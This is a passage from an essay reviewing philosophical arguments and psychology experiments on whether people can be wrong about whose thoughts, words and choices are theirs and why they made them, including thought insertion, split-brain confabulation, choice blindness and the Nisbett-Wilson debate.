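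One might object that the patient must have tried to work out who the thinker was, so healthy people must do the same, even though they always get it right. Salje replies that this assumes healthy and delusional judgments have the same structure. The patient needs some step to get from the thought to Chris, but the judgment "I am thinking this" may not need one.

Salje's defence depends on the definition of immunity. Shoemaker held that to be aware of a pain is already to be aware that one is in pain, and Evans wrote that there is "no gap" between knowing by introspection that someone has a property and knowing that one has it oneself. If this is what immunity means, thought insertion is a counterexample, because the patient knows that someone is thinking the thought but doesn't know that it is her. Salje thinks this is a good reason to reject the definition. People might fail to recognise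 their own thoughts because of self-deception, trauma, drugs or brain damage. If nobody failed in this way on some occasion, we would learn that none of these things had interfered, but little about how introspection works. But if somebody wrongly claimed a thought as their own, that would show that introspection involves picking out a person and recognising that person as oneself.

This saves the thesis but narrows what follows from it. Many philosophers have taken immunity to show that introspection presents people to themselves as themselves, and Salje concludes that introspection does this only if nothing interferes. Palmira objects that the Yellowstone mistake is both a denial and a misidentification, so one can't dismiss thought insertion just because the patients are denying something. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that denials are immune too, but it gives no example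 of someone wrongly claiming a thought. A listener therefore has more reason to trust "this thought is mine" than "this thought isn't mine". But even "this thought is mine" is safe only if people never have introspective access to anyone else's thoughts.

### Twins joined at the brain

David Rosenthal has suggested that someone might be introspectively aware of a state outside her own mind in dissociative identity disorder (formerly called multiple personality disorder), if one personality is aware of another's pain and takes it for its own. Langland-Hassan objects in *Introspective Misidentification* that psychiatrists regard such a patient as a single person, so there is no second person for the pain to belong to. He thinks the Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are a better example. The twins, who are joined at the head, were four years old when Dominus described them in *Could Conjoined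 Twins Share a Mind* (2011).

Brain scans show a connection at or near each girl's thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses. Otherwise each twin has her own brain, with two hemispheres. The evidence about what the connection does is anecdotal. When her mother covered her eyes, Krista seemed able to say that someone was holding a toy pony in front of Tatiana. Tatiana, facing the other way, seemed to know when and where someone was tickling Krista. One twin reportedly loves ketchup, but when she eats it, her sister, who can't stand the taste, tries to get it off her own tongue. No controlled studies had confirmed these abilities when Dominus wrote, and Langland-Hassan found nothing in the published reports to suggest that either girl had ever mistaken her sister's experience for her own.

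We can reasonably infer from the scans and anecdotes that sensory signals cross from one brain to the other. This alone would not threaten immunity, because the signals might produce a copy of Tatiana's visual experience in Krista's brain, and Krista would then be introspecting her own experience. Langland-Hassan's argument requires a single experience, located in Tatiana's brain, that both girls are aware of through introspection. He claims only that this could happen. He also has to assume that introspecting an experience is a separate process from having it. Shoemaker rejected this view, but Langland-Hassan needs it only to be possible.

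Even if there is only one experience, it might belong to both girls, in which case neither could be wrong to claim it. Langland-Hassan thinks the natural view is that an experience in Tatiana's visual cortex is Tatiana's. Saying that it becomes Krista's as soon as she introspects it would give introspection an implausible power to make an experience one's own. The best reason for saying so is that a state closely connected with the rest of a person's mind is part of that mind. But such a connection has to be reliable over time, while introspection can take an instant. If the link between the brains worked only now and then, Krista might briefly become aware of Tatiana's experience and, while distracted, think "I am having an experience of a toy pony". She would be wrong only about whose experience it was.

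This is harder to accept for pain. If Krista felt a pain in Tatiana's brain, Langland-Hassan would say that the pain was not Krista's, although other people would still have a duty to her to stop it. Coliva would say that it was Krista's because she felt it. Better scans might reveal whether the twins have one experience or two, but they couldn't settle whose pain it is, because both philosophers could agree about everything that happens in the two brains and still disagree about what makes an experience someone's own. The case shows that the immunity of "I am in pain" depends on a disputable view about ownership. It gives no reason to doubt such reports from people whose brains are not connected to anyone else's.

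### A hand that seems to be someone else's

Some people who have had a stroke believe that one of their limbs, usually a hand, belongs to another person, a condition called somatoparaphrenia. Lane and Liang (2011), in *Self-Consciousness and Immunity*, discuss a patient, FB, who said that her left hand was her niece's. Gabriella Bottini and colleagues had blindfolded her and tested her sense of touch. When the examiner said "I am going to touch your left hand" and did so, FB reported feeling nothing. When the examiner announced a touch on her niece's hand and then touched the same hand, she reported feeling it. On 36 other trials the examiner announced a touch but did not touch her, and FB never reported one, so she was not just agreeing with the examiner.

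Lane and Liang conclude that FB was aware of a sensation and wrong about who was having it, which would violate immunity. But she may have meant only that she felt a touch in her niece's hand, which would be a mistake about whose hand it was, not about who felt the touch. Lane and Liang think that "I am introspectively aware of my niece's sensation" captures her experience better, but this is their reconstruction, not something FB said. Langland-Hassan points out that even if they are right, she was disowning a sensation, not claiming somebody else's.

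A single patient can refute a theory that rules out an error by showing that the error is possible, but can't show how common it is. Bernhard Baier and Hans-Otto Karnath, whose figures Lane and Liang report, examined 79 consecutive stroke patients with damage to the right side of the brain and found that six attributed a limb to someone else. That is a rate of about 8% for such patients, but it can't be used to estimate the rate in healthy people. Reports of thought insertion can't be used for this either, because psychiatrists mostly see people whose experiences have become a problem. Someone who occasionally disowned an ordinary thought and then forgot about it would probably never appear in a case report.

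### Owning an act and inventing the reason

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Some people who have had this operation, known as split-brain patients, readily accept that an act was theirs but invent a reason for it. The classic example is a trial with a teenage patient called P.S., which Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in *The Integrated Mind* (1978).

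P.S. looked at a point in the middle of a screen while the experimenters flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to the right of the point and a snowy scene to the left, too briefly for him to move his eyes. What a person sees on one side goes to the opposite hemisphere, so the claw went to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and the snow went to his right. He then pointed to the pictures in a set that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left hemisphere mainly controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When the experimenters asked why, he said he had seen a claw and picked the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

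P.S. didn't mention the snow, which was the obvious reason for choosing a shovel. He presented his explanation as a fact, not a guess, and he explained his choices similarly on other trials. The experimenters could tell he was confabulating because they knew what they had shown to each side of his brain. Unlike the patients with thought insertion, he didn't say that somebody else was responsible for what his left hand had done.

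Later work has complicated the usual view that these patients can describe only what appears on the right and can respond to things on the left only with the left hand. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare a picture on one side with one on the other. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and they located and identified it well above chance, whether they answered in words or with either hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious person. Other researchers, including Gazzaniga, replied that one hemisphere can cue the other, for instance through small movements that the other detects, so the patients' answers don't show that their consciousness is undivided.

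This dispute affects what kind of mistake P.S. made. If his hemispheres were two separate subjects, the speaking one claimed a choice that the other had made, which is misidentification as well as confabulation. If he was one person, he was right that he had chosen the shovel and wrong only about why. The results of Pinto and colleagues favour the view that he was one person, although they come from two other patients. They also weaken the assumption that the speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow.

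Gazzaniga later argued that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations in this way. P.S.'s case alone isn't enough to establish this, because in a healthy brain the hemisphere that speaks can get information from the other through the corpus callosum, so it may not need to guess.

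## Experiments in which people mistake the source of their own words and choices

Healthy people also mistake the source of their own words and actions, and psychologists can cause these mistakes by hiding or swapping the source. The experimenter then knows what each person said or did and can count the mistakes, which is rarely possible with case reports.

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out what became the leading explanation for mistakes about the source of a memory, that people infer where a memory came from by its qualities. For instance, remembering the effort of thinking something up suggests that one invented it. An encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring* gives the example of trying to decide whether one took one's medicine or only thought about taking it. People usually make these inferences without noticing, and they make mistakes when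 a memory has misleading qualities or when they don't check it carefully.

### Other people's ideas remembered as one's own

Most experiments on cryptomnesia, also called unconscious plagiarism, follow the group naming task that Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989. According to a blog at Southern Methodist University, where Brown taught, each student gave four answers in each category, such as sports or four-legged animals. Brown and Murphy then asked the students to write down their own answers, and after that to think of new ones. The Marginalian reports that 75% of the students included at least one of somebody else's answers when listing their own, and 70% did so when trying to think of new ones.

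These figures make the mistake look more common than it was, because they count people rather than answers. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) puts the rate at 3 to 9% of cases. Both figures can be right, because each student had several chances to make a mistake. If there were four categories and a student gave sixteen answers, an 8% chance of error on each would mean about a three-in-four chance of at least one mistake. The rate also depends on the task. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) describes experiments in which people took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students.

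Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out two problems with the original design. Brown and Murphy required each student to recall as many answers as they had first given, so a student who could remember only three of their four answers had to guess the last one or write down an answer they knew wasn't theirs. The design also couldn't detect students who mistakenly credited their own ideas to others, because they never had to recall what the others had said.

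Hollins and colleagues therefore asked people to recall both their own answers and their partner's, and let them write down as many or as few as they liked. In their first experiment, 40 students worked in pairs, taking turns to think of words beginning with two given letters, such as BE. After three minutes of Sudoku, they tried to recall their own words for half of the letter pairs and their partner's words for the other half. They listed their own words as their partner's more often than they listed their partner's words as their own.

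This apparent bias towards generosity disappears when the errors are grouped by who produced the word. Of the words they recalled, the students credited 11% of their own and 17% of their partner's to the wrong person, a difference well within chance. In a later experiment, 19 people sorted everything they could recall from a similar task into two columns, one for each partner. After a day, they put 6% of their own ideas and 9% of their partner's in the wrong column. After a week, the figures were 17% and 22%, and again the difference was not statistically reliable.

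Hollins and colleagues' explanation is that people remember their own ideas better, so someone trying to recall her partner's ideas keeps coming across her own and lists some of them as her partner's. Anyone reading the students' lists should therefore have trusted "this was my idea" more than "this was my partner's". Salje's argument about inserted thoughts also supports trusting "mine" more than "not mine", but for a different reason. In the students' case, the difference depends only on which memories come to mind most easily and on who contributed what. In earlier recognition experiments that Hollins and colleagues review, people claimed others' ideas more often when they had supplied a larger share of the ideas themselves. Someone like Ruth, who wrote most of a document, may therefore be especially likely to claim the few paragraphs she didn't write.

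### Another person's hand in the mirror

Unlike the people in these memory experiments, who weren't deceived about whose ideas were whose, people in an experiment Torsten Nielsen published in 1963 were deceived about whose hand they were seeing. Nielsen asked them to draw along a straight line, then secretly inserted a mirror so that they saw another person's hand where they expected to see their own. As long as both hands followed the line, people experienced the other hand as theirs and felt that they were controlling it.

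The other person then drew a curve to the right. People still mistook the hand for their own, but they now felt that it was moving against their will, and they steered their real hand to the left to compensate. They were right that they weren't making the movement. Healthy people can therefore experience a hand as their own without feeling that they control it, much as Campbell thinks that people with thought insertion can have a thought without producing it. *The alien-hand experiment* (2005) returned to Nielsen's procedure and analysed what 26 people said about it. The study included a group of women with bulimia among the 26 because people with eating disorders are widely thought to have a distorted image of their bodies.

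A related experiment shows that a feeling of control can depend on what someone was thinking just beforehand. In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had people watch themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that this person's hands appeared where the participant's own would normally be. Participants felt more control over the hands if they heard an instruction before each movement, but not if they heard it afterwards. This result is weaker than Nielsen's, because people can feel some control over a hand without believing it is their own.

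### Hearing oneself say a different word

Lind, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden did something similar to Nielsen, but replaced what people heard themselves say rather than what they saw. In *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (2014), they gave 78 people a Stroop test, in which people see colour names written in various colours and have to name the colour of the letters. Participants wore headphones that blocked most outside sound and played their own voice back to them. On four of the 250 trials, a participant said "grey" but heard a recording of themselves saying "green" earlier in the test, or the reverse. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

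The swap was well disguised. The Swedish words for the two colours, *grå* and *grön*, sound alike, and the planted word was always the one spelled out on the screen, so it sounded like the usual slip in a Stroop test. The headphones played the voice somewhat louder than normal speech to cover any sound that leaked in. As a control, the researchers asked the same question after four ordinary trials, and 99.4% of the time participants correctly repeated what they had said.

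The researchers discarded failed trials and every swap after a participant's first detection, because the participant would then have been on guard. This left 155 swaps to analyse. When the recording started within a window of 5 to 20 milliseconds, participants detected 32% of the swaps, and most of these detections were only vague suspicions. With worse timing, they detected more than half.

In Lind and colleagues' main result, participants accepted the planted word as their own in 85% of the 91 swaps they did not detect. In 35 of these swaps, they answered the question with the planted word. In another 15, they corrected themselves as if they had made a slip ("I mean grey"). In 27, they gave the right answer but said in an interview at the end that they had been correcting a mistake. This last group is weaker evidence because it relies on participants' memories of single trials after the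 test was over.

The 85% also leaves out the swaps that people detected. With these included, participants accepted the planted word in 62% of the well-timed swaps. The participants who accepted swaps were not a separate, gullible group, since most of the 78 participants suspected something at least once. The researchers dropped each person's data after their first detection, so the 64 detections in the analysis should come from 64 different people.

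According to one common theory of speech, people have a clear message in mind before they speak and check their speech against it, so they should notice straight away if someone replaces a whole word. Lind and colleagues concluded that speakers instead listen to themselves partly to find out what they have said. Meekings and colleagues questioned this inference in a commentary, and Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) defended it in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*. The participants clearly chose their words before hearing them, because they named the right colour about 98% of the time. The experiment shows that hearing a different word a moment later can override whatever memory they had of that choice.

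People probably accept a planted word only when it is believable. Lind and colleagues expect that someone who named a picture of a cat and heard "mat" would distrust the recording. They think people would accept planted words in ordinary conversation, where there is often no single right thing to say, but they did not test this. Researchers have since planted words in the output of language models to see whether the models accept them.

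### Defending a choice one did not make

In an earlier study by members of the same group, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. On three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected. The participant picked it up and immediately explained why they had chosen it.

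The researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 13% of these at the time. They had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose, and even those with unlimited time and fairly dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. The researchers then interviewed everyone. At the end of the interview, they described the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed it pick out the faces that might have been swapped. With every detection from these interviews added, including doubtful ones, the total was at most 26%. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

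Participants also overestimated how observant they were. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described an experiment like this one to those who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them thought they would have spotted a swap. Their confidence that they knew what they had chosen was therefore not good evidence that they did.

Two things go wrong in these trials. First, the participant thinks she picked the face in her hand, when the experimenter did. She mistakes the source of the outcome by wrongly claiming it as her own. This differs slightly from claiming a paragraph that Tomas wrote, because nobody judged this face the more attractive. She is right only that somebody's decision put the photograph in her hand.

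The participant then gives a reason. In the researchers' illustration, a man says that he chose a woman because of her dark hair. That can't be his real reason, because the woman he chose was blonde. He has confabulated, much as the split-brain patient P.S. did when he explained why he had chosen the shovel. But if he mistakenly believes that he chose the dark-haired woman a few seconds ago, it is reasonable for him to look at her and say what he likes about her.

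Some participants were wrong about which face they had chosen, but still gave a reason that seems to have survived from their original choice. The reason fitted only the face they had really chosen. For example, they praised a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Many other reasons, such as that the woman had a nice face, would have suited either photograph, so we can't tell whether participants invented them.

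Johansson and colleagues also compared these explanations with ones that the same people gave for choices the experimenter had not swapped. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident they were, which shows that a listener can't pick out the invented reasons by how they sound. The researchers suggest that, on a radical reading, this casts doubt on ordinary explanations too, and we would need an argument for thinking that those are truthful. The comparison isn't enough to support that reading. The explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, which leaves little room for differences to show. Even if the two kinds sounded identical in a longer interview, they could have different origins, because someone with a false belief about what she chose may sound just like someone with a true one.

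The participants may have hardly looked at the faces, or they may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. The researchers' preliminary experiments provide some evidence against the first explanation. In these, a computer switched the pictures while participants were moving the cursor towards their choice. Twenty people choosing between abstract patterns detected 19% of the switches, and 22 people choosing between women's faces detected 32%. Eighteen people choosing between men's faces detected 37%, and eye-tracking confirmed that they had looked at the pictures before and after choosing. Politeness is harder to rule out, although participants had several chances to speak up in the interviews. The researchers accept that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them. The low detection rates therefore apply to people with no reason to be suspicious,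 like most people explaining an everyday choice.

Earlier work on invented reasons, such as Nisbett and Wilson's, mostly compared groups, so it could rarely show that a particular person's explanation was wrong. The card trick can show this, at least when the person mentions something that only the rejected face had. Swaps can also produce the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement.

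### Crediting one's own answers to somebody else

The most serious real-world example of wrongly disowning an act is facilitated communication, a technique for people who cannot speak because of autism, cerebral palsy or another condition. A helper supports the person's hand at a keyboard. People who had never spoken seemed to produce whole essays this way. In one test, researchers asked the helper and the client different questions through headphones, and the typed answers matched the helper's questions. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report that successive reviews have found no evidence that the messages come from the clients. Hundreds of helpers have still insisted that they do, and so many people are unlikely to be lying.

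In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow tried to reproduce the helpers' mistake with students. They first asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students still gave the right answer to 82% of the easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, compared with 54% of the hard ones. Offering a $50 prize for the most random answers did not reduce this effect in a second experiment with 60 students. The students' knowledge therefore affected their answers even though, like the helpers, they were trying not to use it.

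Nineteen other students then acted as helpers. Each put two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys while a partner's fingers rested on top, and tried to sense from the partner's tiny muscle movements which key the partner wanted to press. The partner secretly worked for the experimenters and heard only the question numbers, so that they couldn't give any clues. The helpers got 87% of the easy questions right, which must have been due to their own knowledge. Yet when Wegner and colleagues asked the helpers whose influence had determined the answers, the helpers gave the partner 36% of the credit on average. All of them gave the partner some credit, and six of the nineteen gave the partner more than half.

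Helpers' beliefs about the technique changed how much credit they gave their partner. In the next experiment, 66 students first watched a film that either promoted or debunked facilitated communication. Those who saw the favourable film gave the partner 41% of the credit, compared with 24% among those who saw the debunking film, but the films did not affect how many questions they got right. In a final experiment with 70 students, those who only tried to empathise with the partner, without touching them, still gave the partner 32% of the credit. Wegner and colleagues concluded that producing an action and judging who produced it are separate processes, and that the judgment depends partly on who seems a plausible author.

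Most of these students still rated themselves as the main influence, so they only partly disowned their answers. Wegner and colleagues also acknowledge that they had encouraged the students to think the technique could work, which could have raised the ratings. The ratings are also hard to interpret because each student gave a single rating for all the answers, and half of the fifty questions in the first of these helper experiments were personal ones about the partner, such as whether the partner was a vegetarian. A student who guessed from the partner's appearance might fairly say that the partner had influenced the answer, without thinking that the partner's fingers had moved. The effect of the films is better evidence, because this problem would affect both groups equally.

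### Whether these mistakes threaten immunity

The participants in these experiments judged what they had said by listening, whose hand was moving by looking, and who had thought of an idea by remembering. On Evans's test, a judgment made on such grounds can depend on an identification, such as "that hand is mine", and no defender of immunity claims that these judgments are immune. If Nielsen's participants had learned about the mirror, they could still have said that somebody's hand was curving to the right, which is the usual mark of a misidentification. None of the experiments involved a report like "I have a headache", so they don't refute the thesis that some reports are immune.

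These experiments may show that immunity to misidentification covers fewer reports than one would expect. People don't normally think they know what they have just said by listening, as they would with another speaker. If Lind and colleagues are right that hearing always contributes to this knowledge, then "I said grey" is at least partly open to misidentification even when nobody has tampered with the headphones. A defender of immunity could reply that the same sentence can rest on different grounds, so a speaker who relies only on her intention to say "grey" can't mistake another person's word for hers. This may be true, but it doesn't help a listener much, because the participants in the experiment couldn't tell when they were relying on their ears.

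Memory is a harder case for the philosophers. Evans held that someone who remembers doing something does not first consider whose past the memory comes from. According to the source-monitoring framework, people infer, usually without noticing, whether a remembered idea was their own or someone else's. Coliva and Palmira hold that the grounds of a judgment are whatever explains why the person made it. If so, this inference seems to be one of the grounds, and "I thought of that" would depend on an identification. Evans could answer that an unnoticed process in the brain is not a premise the person believes. He could also answer that the students were only guessing about ideas they had heard, and did not remember from the inside having thought of them. The second answer is plausible for many of the errors, but it requires a way to tell real memories of one's own acts from convincing guesses,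 and the person remembering often can't tell them apart.

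## Experiments on how well people explain and predict themselves

People can know that a choice was their own and still be wrong about why they made it, or about what they will do next time. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people cannot observe the causes of their own judgements and choices. In their view, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties and come up with a plausible answer, without looking inward. Such answers are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones.

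### Causes that people overlooked

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to influence the later answers. For example, they expected memorising "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, on average doubling the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box".

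When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students were really aware of the influence. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the word pair had actually influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

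By the same figures, about half the students who gave a target answer after seeing the cue would have given it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may be the true explanation for some of them, and the experiment can't show which ones. But the students as a group didn't mention the cue, even though it had doubled their chance of giving the answer.

For their most famous experiments, Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by in shops which of several garments was the best quality. In one study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in another, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to prefer whatever was furthest to the right, choosing the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

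Since the stockings were identical, no difference in quality could explain the preference. But a shopper who said she liked the knit may still have been describing a real step in her decision. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have held off choosing the garments they saw first, as they do when shopping around. If this habit made the last pair look finer to her, and she chose it because it looked finer, she was right about her reason but unaware of what made the pair look that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study fail to identify what we should expect introspection to reveal.

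People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, which were essentially the same in both versions. They said these features had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made the features seem irritating.

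We can't use these studies to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong. But they admit that they were no better than their participants at judging which factors would have an effect.

### What the observers add

Nisbett and Wilson's argument also depends on the finding that people who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same answers as those who had been in it. Mistakes alone do not show how people arrive at their explanations, because someone could observe her own mental processes unclearly and often misread them.

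The most detailed comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, reported that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then how much each factor had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

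The readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence. Their reports correlated .94 with the real effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), but the observers' guesses correlated .98. The readers' correlations for the other ratings were −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility, and the observers did about as badly.

The tie on intelligence shows that the readers could be accurate without introspection, because everyone knows that good academic credentials make someone seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers' accuracy would have been evidence of awareness only if they had beaten the observers. But the observers' near-perfect score left almost no room to beat them, so the tie doesn't prove that the readers lacked awareness.

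A tie near zero is weaker evidence, because there is no accuracy to explain. The readers may have had no access to what influenced them, but a poor measurement would have given the same result. Each correlation covers only five factors, so if the estimated effects were mostly noise, even a reader with perfect insight would have scored badly. The high scores for the intelligence rating rule out this problem for that rating, but not for the other three.

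Two groups can also fail for different reasons. The better evidence that the readers and observers relied on the same assumptions is that their answers were similar, with correlations of .77 to .89 on the three ratings that both got wrong. But the researchers compared averages, which can hide accurate individual reports. If one reader knew that the coffee had put her off and another knew that it had endeared the applicant to her, both their reports and the effects would cancel out in the average.

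### Objections and replies

Smith and Miller (1978) reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. They argued that the original analysis used inappropriate statistical tests. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had stated their view in such a way that no evidence could refute it.

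Nisbett and Wilson's view looks irrefutable because if someone explains herself wrongly, they say she lacks access to the cause, and if she explains herself correctly, they say she had the right theory. A person with real access should do better than an observer, but Nisbett and Wilson allow that people will sometimes beat observers without it, because they know private facts such as what they were paying attention to, what they intended, and how they have reacted to similar things before. They call this access to "content" and deny that it is access to "process". Unless one can say where content ends and process begins, any advantage over observers can be put down to content. A listener still benefits from these private facts, whether or not they count as access to process.

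*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects to the observer comparison, arguing that an analysis of demand characteristics (cues to the answer the experimenter expects) undermines Nisbett and Wilson's results. Such cues could make participants and observers give similar answers even if the participants knew more than they said. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves accepted that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

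Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied more constructively. They proposed that people can report whatever they are attending to, and can still report it shortly afterwards while it remains in short-term memory. If a researcher asks about something a person never attended to, or asks too late, the person has to infer an answer instead of remembering one. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained most of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson had collected. In one, the experimenter told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked them why. This prompted people to theorize, since they could hardly have remembered how they compared with others.

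The two papers also interpret a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier differently. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then quickly thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson add that some people also saw a useless hint, and all of them credited it instead of the real one. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't report it said the idea came all at once, so they may have had no intermediate steps in memory to report.

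Reports made during a task can be very accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people stated a rule for each card before placing it, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But it isn't clear that a good memory of what happened helps people explain it. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed data from a study that had reported such a benefit, and found no evidence of one.

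A shopper can remember what she noticed about the stockings, but not what she would have chosen had they been in a different order, because that never happened. Yet "Why did you choose those?" is partly a question about what would have changed her choice. People usually ask such questions after the event, and Ericsson and Simon concede in their reply that the answers are then likely to be inferences.

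### What people know about their own priorities

Some recent experiments have found that people know more about their choices than one would expect from this debate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table listed nine features of each home, such as its size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it.

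To check these reports, the researchers estimated the weights from the choices themselves. In the standard model, a home's value to a person is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉, where each *x* is how well the home does on one feature and each *w* is the weight the person gives that feature. The person tends to choose the home with the higher total. If someone keeps choosing the larger home whatever its kitchen is like, the estimated weight is large for size and small for the kitchen.

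Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature or counting all the important features equally. Only 40% of participants used the full method of weighing up every feature. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own choices.

In two versions of the experiment, people chose between homes, and the weights they reported correlated on average .80 and .86 with the weights estimated from their choices. In a third version, people chose between real films, knowing that they would have to watch the trailer of one they had picked, and the average correlation was .57. About half the people choosing homes had relied on one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowered the averages to .75 and .82. People were worse at identifying which shortcuts they had used, with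 between 35% and 47% getting this completely right, compared with about 17% by chance.

The researchers then showed new participants all of one original participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. This is a tougher comparison than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers had no information about any particular reader. These new observers' average correlation was about .63 for homes and .32 for films. The original participants' correlations were higher by .17 and .25, although nobody had paid them to be accurate.

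This result tells us more than either of Nisbett and Bellows's ties, because both groups did better than chance and one could still outperform the other. People seem to have known something about their own choices that the choices themselves didn't reveal. They may not have learned it through introspection. As Morris and colleagues note, someone who lives in Manhattan might infer that she will put up with a small home for a good location. But their findings give reason to doubt that such inferences explain the whole advantage. Observers who were demographically similar to the person they judged did no better, and people with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights.

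Many psychologists would not have predicted these results. Before learning them, 147 researchers who study decision-making guessed on average that the correlation for homes would be .44, and only three guessed .80 or higher.

Morris and colleagues' findings are compatible with the stocking study. Their participants were reporting on features that they had seen listed and deliberately weighed, whereas nobody choosing stockings treats their position on the table as a feature to consider. People could therefore be good at saying which considerations mattered to them and bad at noticing influences they never considered. The researchers acknowledge that influences may be harder to report when a choice isn't laid out so explicitly, as most real choices aren't. In a study of school choice, Cash (2021) found surprisingly low correlations between the weights people stated and the weights their choices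 revealed.

Some evidence suggests that people can notice less obvious influences too. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on eleven well-known biases, such as letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate. People's reports of how much each bias had influenced them correlated between .3 and .45 with its actual influence. These correlations are well above those Nisbett and Bellows found for liking, but they are modest, and they could arise either because people noticed a bias at work or because they had a good theory of which biases affect people. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can even introspect successfully on some biases in vision.

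### Predicting one's own behaviour

The card sorters who put each card where they had said they would predicted their own behavior accurately, but they had already decided what to do and did it within seconds. People are much less accurate about how they would behave in a situation they have never faced. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed in the 1960s that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Nisbett and Wilson report that people who had only read about these experiments predicted that the presence of others would not affect whether they or anyone else helped.

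People often predict others' generosity more accurately than their own. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students at Cornell University whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. Although 83% said they would, the students expected only 56% of their peers to buy one. In the end, 43% did. In another study, students predicted that, given the chance, they would give an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. Students who really had the chance gave $1.53.

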